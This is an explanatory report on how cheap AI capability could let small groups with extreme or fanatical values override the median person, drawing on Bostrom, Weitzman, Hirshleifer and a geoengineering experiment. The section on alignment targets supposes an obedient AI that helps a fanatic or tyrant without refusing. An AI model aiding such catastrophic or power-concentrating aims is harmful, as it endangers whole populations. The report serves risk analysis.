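# Cheap capability and the influence of extreme values: when small determined groups, not the median person, decide outcomes

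## What does it mean for extreme values to gain influence as capability gets cheap?

Most large undertakings have needed the help of many people. Armies needed soldiers, churches needed congregations, and weapons programmes needed engineers. Whoever led such a project had to want something that enough others could accept, or had to pay or frighten them into helping. Artificial intelligence (AI) may weaken that dependence. *Cheap capability* means that a few people with AI can reach a goal that once took many people, much money or rare skill. This can affect whose values shape the world, because people whose goals are far from everyone else's have usually been short of helpers, and AI can do the work that helpers would have done.

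In ordinary words, the claim is this. In a population of billions somebody wants almost anything one can think of, including things that nearly everyone else would hate. So far this has mattered less than it might have, since wanting something and getting it are far apart. If AI closes much of that distance, a handful of people could bring about results that the majority would have rejected, had anyone asked them. The argument has three premises:

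1. Values vary widely. The value distribution of a population, meaning the way its members' goals spread out from common and moderate ones to rare and extreme ones, has long thin tails.
2. Friction has kept people with rare values from acting on them at scale. Friction here means the cost in skill, money, time, secrecy and recruits that stands between wanting something and achieving it.
3. AI lowers friction.

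In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom argued for versions of the first two, mostly using nuclear weapons as his example. He assumes "a wide and recognizably human distribution of motives" and, at its edge, an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. His reason for believing such people exist is close to the law of large numbers. If a randomly chosen person has some small chance of being willing to blow up a city, whether from ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, greed or curiosity, then a large enough population contains people who are willing.

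Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and physicists later found that a weapon takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. When Bostrom wrote, nine states had nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knew, no non-state group had ever had one. Bostrom thinks it plausible that, if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make a bomb, hundreds of individuals would each have destroyed at least one city. He thinks we avoided this by luck, because physics happened to make the bombs hard to build.

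The more damage a single success does, the less easy a destructive act has to be before it threatens everyone. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people working for a year to make a weapon. If they can make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities probably survive, but if they can make a germ that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation to fall within a few years. He considers it an open question whether any such technology remains to be discovered, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none does.

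The premise that AI lowers friction is the newest and has the least history behind it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would lower the barriers for rogue actors to cause catastrophe. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, similarly expects AI to keep lowering the barrier to destruction on an ever larger scale unless somebody takes countermeasures (quoted in City AM, *How seriously should we take Anthropic founder's 'civilisational threat' essay?*). These predictions come from people close to the technology and need to be checked against what attackers have actually lacked.

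As more people become able to commit some act, it becomes more likely that at least one of them is willing, even if nobody's values change. Let *p* be the share of people who would commit the act if they could, and *N* the number who can. If willingness and ability are independent, the chance that at least one person has both is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose *p* is one in a million, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance is then about 0.1 per cent if a thousand people are able to act, and about 63 per cent if a million are. If a hundred million are able, we should expect about a hundred of them to be willing.

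The independence assumption is doubtful, and it could fail in either direction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying both that most individual bad actors are disturbed people whose behaviour is unpredictable and that many terrorists are at least relatively well educated. If disturbed people have mostly lacked skill, spreading it reaches the very people who lacked it, and the number of dangerous people grows faster than *N*. If many would-be attackers were already competent, something other than skill held them back, and AI may change less than the formula implies.

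Even if all three premises are true, they support only the conclusion that people with rare values will act on them more often and with more effect. Whether those people *decide* the outcome depends on the decision rule, the way many people's wishes or acts produce one result. One person who releases a germ can impose the consequences on everyone, but one person's vote has almost no effect, however passionate the voter is. AI also makes it easier for moderate people to act, including those whose job is to stop attacks.

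### Three ways of being extreme

In this report, extreme values are values far from the population's median, either in what a person wants or in how strongly they want it. Calling values extreme does not imply that they are wrong. In everyday speech, "extreme" also describes a willingness to use methods that others rule out, and conflating these meanings causes much confusion.

Someone's values can be extreme because they want an unusual thing, want a common thing with unusual intensity, or want what most people want but accept no limits on how they get it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, a 2024 wiki entry by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, reproduces Grace's example of a person with an unusual goal, who wants all things to be red. He is harmless if he can only paint his own house. A parent who would sell the family home for a small chance of curing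 a sick child has a very common goal but unusual intensity. Bostrom's list of people who might use an easy bomb includes extortionists, who accept no limits on means but whose goal is presumably money.

A person can lack restraint without caring much about the result. Bostrom's list also includes people who would set off a bomb just to see what would happen. The difficulty used to stop them almost automatically, because nobody spends ten years and a fortune on idle curiosity, and only people with intense wishes would go that far. As the time and money required fall, the people who begin to matter are partly a different group from the zealots, who were always willing to spend both.

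In *What is extremism?*, the philosopher Quassim Cassam (2024) divides the subject a little differently, into extremism of ideology (a position at one end of a political spectrum), of methods (classically violence) and of mindset (hostility to compromise, a preoccupation with purity, thinking in terms of us and them). He stresses that what counts as ideological extremism depends on the time. A century ago many people would have called the suffragettes extreme, and earlier generations could have said the same of those who opposed slavery. Martin Luther King Jr. accepted the label "extremist" and asked whether one would be an extremist for injustice or for justice. Cassam thinks King was at best partly right and would rather call him a radical, because radicalism as Cassam understands it involves no commitment to violence.

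Abolitionists' values were once far from the median. If cheap capability gives influence to people with rare values, it gives influence to some future abolitionists too, and a safeguard that suppressed all rare values would also suppress the values of these future abolitionists.

### Fanatical values

The worry is greatest about a narrower group, people with fanatical values. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) defines ideological fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty about facts and morals; a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them"; and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. *Fanatical values* here means values with all three features. The certainty typically rests on one authority seen as infallible, such as a holy book, a leader or a party, so fanatics treat doubt itself as evil. The enemy group can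 include anyone who disputes part of the doctrine, as when Stalin had Trotskyists executed.

Each feature comes in degrees, and the most dangerous cases are high on all of them. Althaus and co-authors imagine a "Bayesian Nazi", someone who holds Nazi beliefs as probabilities and could therefore still change his mind. They argue that a person who doesn't hate an out-group has no motive for mass harm, and that someone who isn't ready to use violence won't act on even the most hateful belief. They treat the combination of features as the danger, and how many people have it is a separate and difficult empirical question.

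Althaus and co-authors use Martin Luther King Jr. to show that strong moral conviction doesn't require fanaticism. His views were radical for his time and he held them with great conviction, but he remained open to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and explicitly opposed violence. Fanaticism also differs from malevolence, by which they mean elevated traits such as psychopathy and sadism. The serial killer Ted Bundy had little or no ideology, and many fanatics are sincere and ready to die for their cause. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would include both malevolent people and fanatics.

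The word "fanaticism" also has an unrelated technical meaning in decision theory, which confuses readers of this literature. There it is the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous good is better than the certainty of a large one. Someone who maximises expected value is committed to this view if value has no upper limit, because for any sure good of size *v* and any probability *ε* above zero, a gamble that yields more than *v*/*ε* with probability *ε* has a higher expected value. The idea goes back to Pascal's wager about God. A person can hold it without being certain of anything, having enemies or treating others badly, and Althaus and co-authors set it aside as a different subject.

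In ordinary use, "fanatic" has long been an insult. Katsafanas, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism*, traces its rise to the sixteenth century, when Martin Luther used it for Anabaptists and other reformers who claimed direct inspiration from God. The standard case was Thomas Müntzer, a preacher who put his own revelations above scripture and helped to lead the German Peasants' War of 1524–1525, in which about 100,000 peasants died. Luther wanted reasonable people to "smite, slay and stab" such men, which suggests that accusers were not always more moderate than the people they accused. Locke and Hume later argued that the fanatic mistakes a feeling of certainty for proof. Voltaire wrote more about fanaticism's cruelty and how it spreads, and his worst example was the massacre of Protestants in Paris on Saint Bartholomew's night in 1572. By the nineteenth century, both abolitionists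 and their opponents were being called fanatics.

Katsafanas finds three features in most of these writers' accounts of fanaticism: unwavering commitment, rigid certainty, and willingness to impose costs on oneself and others. These partly overlap with the definition above. They leave out hatred of an out-group, though it returns in his own theory. In that theory, the fanatic has a "sacred" value, one that he will not trade away, consider trading away, or let any argument dislodge. He differs in three ways from the many ordinary people who have such values: his sense of who he is would collapse without the value, he feels it is threatened whenever others do not accept it, and he identifies with a group defined by it. Katsafanas thinks that stories of collective grievance spread this condition from person to person. If he is right, the tails of the value distribution can grow, and one should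 not treat *p* in the arithmetic above as a constant.

Philosophers disagree about whether a fanatic can have a good cause. In 1856 the American abolitionist John Brown and his sons dragged five supporters of slavery from their houses and hacked them to death, and in 1859 he raided a federal armory, hoping to start an uprising. Cassam defines fanatics as people who pursue perverted ideals, which would exclude Brown. Katsafanas counts him as a fanatic with a just cause, just as someone can be stubborn about something true. Althaus and co-authors also define fanaticism by how people hold their values, so their definition could include someone like Brown, though it is debatable whether he saw the slaveholders as irredeemable. Katsafanas' usage seems more useful here, because it lets us ask how a person will behave with more power before we settle whether his cause is right.

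### How ordinary values turn extreme

A second argument does not depend on unusual people. In their AI Impacts entry, Grace, Young and Hart observe that people who agree about what would be good in the present world may want incompatible things once they have far more power. AI may give some people or groups that power, and they may use it in ways that are catastrophic by the standards of most others. Their example is a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With enough control, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient pleasure-producing systems, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each could regard the other's future as a near-total loss.

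In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander offered an explanation for why agreement breaks down in this way. He notes that arm strength and grip strength are closely correlated, yet the person with the strongest arm usually does not have the strongest grip. The same is true of measures of happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report positive emotions, and African countries when people say how meaningful their lives are. Two people with slightly different ideas of happiness will agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, and may discover their difference only when they compare Costa Rica with Finland.

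Alexander argues that moral systems developed around the same familiar cases, such as that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, and that nothing makes them agree outside those cases. He admits that his statistics understate the problem. Someone with a very strong grip at least has a fairly strong arm, but a religious believer would see a universe of euphoric nerve tissue as an abomination rather than a second choice. Alexander therefore compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share the track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger can take any of them for that stretch, but they later split, with one going to Richmond and another to Warm Springs at the opposite end of the map.

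The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2024 essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, reaches the same conclusion from the theory of AI risk. A standard argument in that field is that an AI with slightly wrong goals would be disastrous, because two measures of value can agree over a limited range of options but diverge when a powerful agent searches a vastly larger range for whatever scores highest on one of them. Carlsmith points out that this argument, as usually stated, applies to humans too. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, have similar temperaments and move in the same circles. With unlimited power, the former would seek universal bliss and the latter an empty universe. Two selfish people would diverge in the same way, since each wants good things for themselves.

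Surveys and history show how much values vary at people's present level of power, where most people's values lead them to want similar things. The differences that matter once capability is easy to obtain could be much larger, and could exist among people whom nobody would now call extreme.

The main counterargument, which the AI Impacts entry gives, is that people might substantially agree after long enough reflection. The utilitarian might realize he cares about more than pleasure, and the believer might find room for other people's projects. Carlsmith calls this kind of convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". That seems fair, but divergence after reflection is also a conjecture, supported mainly by thought experiments about agents who follow one principle to its limit. Alexander himself is repelled by both extremes in his railway analogy, and many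 people who felt the same might choose to stop well short of either.

Another reply is that societies rely partly on nobody being strong enough to impose their values on everyone else, and have never depended on everybody having the same values. AI might upset that balance. Carlsmith doubts that we should judge people by what they would do as dictators of the universe, and he thinks a great many humans would do far better in that role than a machine with an arbitrary goal. One reader of his essay objected that if powerful strangers with different values were bad for us as such, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, yet it seems false that a person does better in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. This is a reason to doubt a general fear of other people's values, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the danger of one person or group holding nearly all the power.

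Scarcity also matters. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but both projects may need the same limited energy. People who want only a limited amount can share. The variance argument is therefore strongest for insatiable goals under concentrated power, and fairly weak as a forecast for a world in which many people each gain a little.

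### What an AI is built to serve

How much friction AI removes, and for whom, depends partly on its *alignment target*, meaning what the AI is built to serve. Proposed targets fall into three broad kinds.

Researchers call an AI *intent-aligned* when it succeeds in serving its user's wishes. The three-premise argument applies most directly to this kind of AI, because a fanatic who once had to find willing accomplices can now use an AI that does not refuse. Althaus and co-authors remark that an AI aligned with Stalin "probably won't usher in utopia", and they suspect that the worst futures could come from an obedient AI controlled by the wrong people.

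It can instead serve idealised preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. The hope that this will make extreme values harmless relies on something like the convergence that Carlsmith finds undefended. Althaus and co-authors think fanatics might endorse their values even with that knowledge and reflection.

An AI system can instead follow written principles, which apply even when its user wants something else after careful reflection. A rule against helping to make biological weapons restores an obstacle for everyone who asks for that help. But the values of the person or committee who writes the principles also fall somewhere in the distribution.

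## When does an outcome follow the median person, and when the most extreme one?

Suppose five people own a lake that is filling with weeds. A cheap powder kills the weeds, and all five owners have to live with whatever amount goes in. One owner wants no powder, two want one sack, another wants two sacks, and the last wants six. Depending on the decision rule, the lake could get anything from no powder to six sacks.

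If the owners vote on pairs of amounts, one sack wins. It beats no powder by four votes to one, two sacks by three to two, and six sacks by four to one. One sack is what the median owner wants, the person in the middle when the five line up by how much powder they favour. The *median voter theorem* generalises this. Under three conditions, the median voter's favourite option beats or ties with every alternative:

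1. The options lie on a single scale, such as sacks of powder.
2. Each voter has one favourite and likes other options less the further they lie from it on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.
3. The voters choose between two options at a time, by simple majority.

Under these conditions, a voter gains no influence by holding a more extreme view. If the keenest owner wanted six hundred sacks, one sack would still win. But the second condition can fail when people hold all-or-nothing views. For example, three voters might be choosing between zero, one and six sacks. The first prefers less powder to more. The second likes one sack best, then six, then zero. The third likes six best, then zero, then one, because he thinks doing too little is worse than doing nothing. Two of the three then prefer zero to one, two prefer one to six, and two prefer six to zero. Because every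 option loses to one of the others, whoever chooses the order of the votes can get any result.

The median in the theorem is the median of those who vote. If the two owners who want one sack don't care enough to vote, the middle one of the remaining three wants two. Intense preferences can therefore affect an election, but only by changing who votes.

Unlike an election, which gives each person one vote, a market produces roughly the average of what people want, weighted by what they can spend. If each owner had a private pond, each could buy the amount he or she wanted without anyone else's agreement, and the shop would sell ten sacks, an average of two per owner. Applied to the shared lake as a crude model, the weighted average is two sacks if the owners are equally rich, and three and a half if the keenest owner has half of all the money and the others share the rest equally.

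Making an extreme wish more extreme changes the average but not the median, so averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the owners averaged the amounts they each claimed to want, the keenest owner could ask for 26 sacks and get exactly six. Exaggerating would gain him nothing in a majority vote, and in a market he would have to pay for the extra sacks.

If every owner has to consent before any powder goes in, the most reluctant owner decides and the lake stays as it is. But if the lake already held six sacks and filtering the powder out required unanimous agreement, the keenest owner would refuse and the level would stay at six. Requiring unanimity preserves whatever already exists, which is the cautious option only if nobody has acted yet.

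Finally, suppose anyone may add powder and nobody can take it out. The owner who wants the most adds sacks until there are six, and the other four end up with more than they wanted.

| Decision rule | Whose wish decides | Sacks in the lake | Sacks if the keenest owner wanted 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The median owner | 1 | 1 |
| Average, equal wealth | Everyone, in proportion to money | 2 | 120.8 |
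| Unanimous consent, starting from none | The most reluctant owner | 0 | 0 |
| Anyone can add, nobody can remove | The keenest owner | 6 | 600 |

### When one person's effort is enough

Economists had studied a similar problem for public goods, which everyone in a community enjoys whether or not they helped provide them. They usually assumed that people's contributions add up, a case Hirshleifer (1983) called *summation*. His paper, *From weakest-link to best-shot*, also described other cases. In a *weakest-link* case, the community gets only the smallest individual contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain, so any one person can limit what everyone gets. In a *best-shot* case, the community gets the largest individual contribution, and the others make no difference.

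A Richmond Fed article about defending the Earth against asteroids gives cuts in greenhouse gases as an example of summation, because one country's cuts are not enough if others keep polluting. Deflecting an asteroid is closer to a best-shot case, since one successful mission protects everybody.

In a correction two years later, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote down a formula that covers the cases between summation and weakest-link. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and give each a weight:

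*X* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

If every weight is one, the formula gives summation. If the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero, it gives weakest-link. It can be extended to best-shot by putting all the weight on the largest contribution. The formula also fits the lake example if the *x*'s stand for what people want. A majority vote puts all the weight on the middle wish, an average spreads it equally, unanimous consent puts it all on the smallest, and a single irreversible act puts it all on the largest.

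Hirshleifer argued that free riding, where people leave the work to others, should be mildest in weakest-link cases, because anyone who shirks lowers the total for everyone, including himself. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing his duty. Free riding should be worst in best-shot cases, where each person can hope that somebody else will do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three cases in a laboratory, with players moving in sequence, and the results strongly supported these predictions.

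All this assumes that people want more of the good and differ only in how much they will contribute. The lake's owners disagree about how much of it is desirable. When people disagree in this way and the largest contribution alone determines the amount, they end up with too much of the good, whereas Hirshleifer expected too little.

The comforting result about weakest-link cases has a similar limit. In Hirshleifer's disasters, the weakest link has a reason to do better because he suffers with everyone else if he fails. If any one of a million people could release a deadly germ, safety would also be a weakest-link good, since it would depend on the least restrained of them, but someone who wants the disaster would have no such reason to prevent it.

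### The free driver

The economist Martin Weitzman (2015) worked out the lake problem in general form in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*. His example was solar geoengineering, which here means putting reflective particles into the stratosphere to block about 1 per cent of incoming sunlight. Volcanoes do this naturally, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth's surface by about half a degree Celsius over the next year or two. Weitzman cites a rough estimate of 8 billion dollars a year for offsetting this century's projected warming, far less than cutting emissions would cost. A determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone if nobody stopped it.

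Efforts to cut emissions suffer from free riders, because each country would like the others to pay. Weitzman sees the opposite danger in geoengineering, a *free driver* whose strong preference sets the outcome for everyone because acting is cheap and others cannot undo it. Countries that are failing to cope with heat might want a lot of cooling, while others fear changed rainfall or damage to the ozone layer. He calls a commodity like cooling a "gob", because it is good for some people and bad for others, depending on how much there is.

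In his model each country *i* has a favourite level *x*ᵢ and suffers a loss if the actual level *y* differs from it:

- if *y* is too high, the loss is λ(*y* − *x*ᵢ)
- if *y* is too low, the loss is (1 − λ)(*x*ᵢ − *y*)

Weitzman assumes that λ is greater than one half, so cooling too much is worse than cooling too little by the same amount. If each country acts in its own interest and nobody can reverse the cooling, *y* ends up equal to the highest *x*ᵢ, the level that only the free driver wanted.

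Suppose that for the lake, too, each sack too many is three times as bad as each sack too few, which means λ = 3/4. The owners' losses then add up to 15 with six sacks, 2.5 with none and 2.25 with one. One sack is the best choice and using none is nearly as good, while the free driver's choice of six causes more than six times the loss. But Weitzman remarks in a footnote that society might be better off at the extreme than with nothing at all. If four owners wanted five sacks and one wanted six, the others would be better off with the keenest owner's six sacks than with none. The harm a free driver does depends on how far his wishes are from everyone else's, so the shape of the value distribution matters.

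As a remedy, Weitzman proposes a vote in which increasing geoengineering would need three-quarters of the votes and reducing it would need only one quarter. He shows that, in his model, this vote settles on the level with the smallest total loss. Raising the level slightly adds λ to the total loss for each person who already has enough, and subtracts 1 − λ for each person who wants more. The total loss therefore falls until the share of people who have enough reaches 1 − λ, which is one quarter here. The three-quarters majority for more cooling disappears at about the same point, because everyone who has enough votes against it.

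The result is the lower quartile of people's wishes, which is more cautious than the median. Simple majority rule is the special case in which both kinds of error are equally bad. With five owners, both rules allow one sack, because four owners approve the first and only two approve a second. The owner who wanted none has 20 per cent of the votes, too few to reverse the decision. If any increase required nine-tenths of the votes, his objection alone would keep the lake free of powder, so a high enough threshold amounts to requiring unanimous consent.

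Weitzman imagines an assembly in which countries have votes in proportion to their population and an executive arm penalises those that disobey. He calls the three-quarters voting threshold somewhat arbitrary and suggests a more cautious person might prefer four-fifths. One advantage over emissions treaties is that countries don't have to bargain over who pays, because the cost is so small.

He also says that the proposal is "almost surely" naive. Few international votes have bound states, and he has no good answer for why a country would take part. The country that most wants geoengineering is the one whose signature matters, and it would give up the most by joining. The model also assumes that everyone suffers equally for each unit of error, so a country facing famine counts for no more than one facing slightly worse summers. That might be a reasonable way to stop people from exaggerating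 how much they care, but it means that the optimality result covers people who want unusual amounts and not people who care unusually strongly.

### If others can undo the act

If a second, equally cheap powder neutralises the first, and the owners can use as much of either as they like, no level is stable. The keenest owner can keep adding the first powder while the most reluctant keeps neutralising it. Weitzman calls this "anarchy with an undefined outcome", and he sets it aside for geoengineering because he thinks the cooling would be difficult to reverse.

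A limit on what each person can do restores a stable outcome. Suppose each owner can add or neutralise up to ten sacks, and all of them care more about the lake than about the price of powder. The owners who want two and six sacks add ten each, hoping to raise the level. The owner who wants none neutralises ten. The two owners in the middle neutralise nine between them, which leaves the lake with one sack, again the amount the median owner wants. However, the owners have used 39 sacks of powder to get the effect of one.

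This also depends on the owners being about equally strong. If the keenest owner could afford fifty sacks and the other four only ten each, those four could neutralise at most forty, so he could add forty-six and end up with six. Easy removal protects the majority from an extreme actor only if their combined ability to remove exceeds his ability to add. This leaves open how such contests go when one side is also more determined.

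Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested both versions with students at the University of Bologna, without mentioning the climate to them. They ran six sessions of 24 students each, in teams of two that discussed each decision and had to agree. Teams played ten rounds against one opponent, then fifteen rounds in groups of six teams. In each group, two teams had an ideal total of 2, two had 6 and two had 10.

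Each round, a team started with 150 units of play money, which the experimenters later converted into euros. It paid 4 for every unit of effort and lost 10 for every unit between the group's total and the team's own ideal. Teams could add up to 15 units to the total, and in half the sessions they could also subtract up to 15. The best total for the group was 6, the median ideal.

| Groups of six teams | Teams can only add | Teams can add or subtract |
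|---|---|---|
| Predicted total | 10 | 6 |
| Average total | 9.8 | 5.97 |
| Predicted earnings, as a share of the best possible | 87% | 67% |
| Actual earnings, as a share of the best possible | 82% | 34% |
| Average earnings of teams with ideal 2 | 70 | 33 |
| Average earnings of teams with ideal 6 | 109 | 67 |
| Average earnings of teams with ideal 10 | 115 | 23 |

When teams could only add, the free driver's wishes prevailed almost exactly as Weitzman's model predicts. The teams that wanted 10 supplied 86 per cent of the effort. They mostly did not hold back for the sake of the others, although people in experiments often do. Abatayo and colleagues suggest that deciding in teams may have made the students less generous.

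When teams could also subtract, the average total was almost exactly what the median teams wanted, but those teams earned much less than they had under the free drivers. Totals varied widely around that average. The total was exactly 6 in only 4.4 per cent of cases, zero or less in about 23 per cent, and 15 or more in about 16 per cent. Groups lost 44 per cent of their potential earnings by missing the best total, twice what they lost through effort spent cancelling each other out.

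Abatayo and colleagues think the teams with extreme ideals avoided all-out effort because they didn't want to start an escalation. This restraint made their behaviour hard to predict, and everyone else kept over- or undercorrecting. The losses from missing the target shrank with practice but never disappeared, and they were far smaller when only two teams played.

The free-driver result seems fairly secure for a game with these payoffs, though it comes from a small number of groups. The collapse under mutual removal might be less severe outside the laboratory, because real governments can talk to each other and make agreements, which the teams could not. Real actors are also rarely as equal as these teams were. Still, being able to undo an extreme actor's actions does not necessarily protect people from him. They may get roughly the outcome they wanted on average and still suffer heavy losses.

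### One willing person among many

The lake has only five owners. As more people become able to act, the median wish barely moves, but the most extreme wish tends to become more extreme. We can calculate how quickly this matters for an act that a person either commits or doesn't.

The chance that at least one of *N* capable people acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, as explained earlier. If *p* is one in a million, this chance is about 1 per cent for 10,000 people, 50 per cent for 693,000, 63 per cent for a million and 99.995 per cent for ten million. While *N* is far below a million, the chance grows almost in proportion to *N*, and halving *p* roughly halves it. Once *N* is far above a million, the act is nearly certain and halving *p* makes little difference. For ten million people, it lowers the chance only to 99.3 per cent.

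When only some attempts succeed, *p* has to be the chance of a successful act. If one attempt in a hundred works, the chance of at least one success among ten million people is about 10 per cent, so competence and luck can still protect a society with many willing people.

The formula's independence assumption can fail even if willingness has nothing to do with ability, because people's choices can depend on a common cause, such as a war or the rise of a violent movement. Suppose that in half of all years nobody would act, and that in the other half each person's chance of acting is two in a million. The average is still one in a million, but with a million capable people, the chance of at least one act in a given year is 43 per cent instead of 63. When acts occur, they are more likely to come in clusters.

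Imitation produces clusters too. Bostrom expects that once somebody had destroyed a city with an easily made bomb, the idea would occur to people everywhere. Copycats cannot affect whether a first attack happens, but they add to the total. The expected number of attacks is *N* × *p* whether or not people's choices are independent, provided *p* includes each person's chance of becoming a copycat. The expected number is therefore the safer figure to rely on when a society could survive one attack but not fifty.

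The apocalyptic residual described earlier is the most extreme destructive case. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it and that no punishment could deter them. In a world of eight billion, that would be over eight thousand people. His figure is a judgement, and establishing the real number would take evidence.

Bostrom doubts that making this group smaller would help much. He estimates that halving it would reduce the risk from easy weapons of mass destruction by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how powerful such a weapon would be. A technology that lets an ordinary person kill a million people might also let them kill a billion, or everyone, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. The number of attackers needed to destroy civilisation is therefore uncertain by a similar factor. Halving the group shrinks it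 by about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 7.5 per cent of the uncertainty if that spans four orders of magnitude.

The estimate would differ for a technology that only a few people could use at first. Bostrom thinks screening the staff of certain biology laboratories could make a real difference in the first years after a dangerous discovery, while few others have the necessary skill and equipment.

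Most harmful outcomes depend on what ordinary actors do, not on the few with unusual motives. Bostrom observes that global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of those who can drive cars did so. Serious damage takes the combined emissions of a great many people with ordinary motives. Likewise, it would not be very alarming that a handful of actors can launch a nuclear first strike if only one in a million such actors would choose to. The danger is that incentives, such as fear that an enemy will strike first, might lead a normal government to strike.

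It remains unsettled whether the destructive limiting case is possible. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with today's limited policing and global governance. Nielsen sees a continuum of positions between the two. He also points out that the answer depends on more than the laws of physics and the state of technology. For example, whether a new germ causes a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can respond to it. If he is right, people have some influence over *N* and over the damage that one act can do, even when they have none over *p*.

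### When well-meaning people act alone

This can happen even when nobody is malicious or has unusual values. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of people who all care only about the common good. Each can start a project that would affect everyone, and each judges independently whether it would do good. They show that the group will start such projects more often than is best, which they call the *unilateralist's curse*.

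The unilateralist's curse happens because the person who acts is the one with the most favourable estimate, which is likely to be too favourable. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" in auctions. Whoever wins an auction may well have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

Suppose a project would do one unit of net harm, and five people estimate its value with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each person has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking the project for a beneficial one. The project goes ahead 58 per cent of the time if any one of them can start it, but only about 3 per cent of the time if a majority must agree. Requiring unanimous consent would almost never let it through, but would also block 58 per cent of projects that do one unit of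 good. In this example, majority rule rarely makes either kind of mistake.

Whether a secret gets out depends on the person most willing to reveal it, because one person can reveal it and nobody can take it back. In his story about easy nuclear bombs, Bostrom imagines a government that bans research to keep the method secret. Somebody who thinks the ban is useless, or that openness does more good than harm, then publishes the method. An entry on the EA Forum (2022), a discussion site for people interested in effective charity, gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as another example of an outcome that one person can bring about.

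To counter the curse, Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone, and discuss three ways to put it into practice. According to the EA Forum entry, members of a group could agree on a decision procedure, talk to each other before acting, or make it a norm to defer to the rest.

These remedies work only if the disagreement is about facts. Suppose the five lake owners all want clear water and live fish, and 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 sacks are their estimates of the right dose. The owner who favours six should notice that nobody else's estimate is above two and suspect he is wrong. If he is sensible, a conversation will stop him. But if he likes a lake with no plants in it, the others' opinions give him no reason to doubt himself. A fanatic combines the two problems, because he may be badly wrong about the facts and he treats other people's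 disagreement as a sign of their corruption.

The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that the historical record does not clearly support a principle of conformity. One possible reason is that many people can share the same error. The calculation above assumes that people's errors are independent, so that the majority's mistakes tend to cancel out. But if most people share a prejudice, as they once did about slavery, a majority vote repeats the error, and someone who ignores the majority may be the only person who gets it right.

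I don't think the two positions are as far apart as the titles suggest, because some mistakes do more harm than others. People who broke with the majority and were wrong have mostly done damage that others could contain. A norm of conformity seems hard to justify for ordinary dissent but much easier for irreversible acts.

### When cheapness favours extremes

Making the powder cheaper greatly helps the keenest owner if he can act alone and the price was stopping him, but it does nothing for him if the five decide by vote. Cheap capability favours extreme values when one actor is enough, the act is hard to reverse and others cannot block it.

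Cheap capability most directly changes the first condition. The strength of an army of ten thousand soldiers is the sum of their efforts, so every soldier who refuses to fight weakens it. If machines can do the soldiers' work, whoever controls the machines can supply the whole sum alone, and the refusals no longer matter. A project that once needed many people's consent can then need only one person's decision, even if neither the law nor people's values have changed.

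Reversal has to be possible without heavy losses. Nobody can withdraw a published weapon recipe or a germ that has begun to spread. A parliament can repeal a bad law, though perhaps only after years of harm. Other cases fall in between, like the experiment in Bologna, where every act was reversible but the teams still lost two-thirds of what they could have earned.

People who try to stop an act, through defences or preventive policing, also benefit from cheaper tools, but they may need to succeed every time. If they have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent. Cheaper tools can therefore favour the attacker even if they improve attack and defence equally, provided they also increase the number of attempts.

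Many acts meet only some of these conditions. One person with AI may be able to write a million political messages in an afternoon, and perhaps nobody can stop him. But if an election decides the outcome, he still has to change the votes of many people who want something else.

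## How many people hold fanatical or destructive values?

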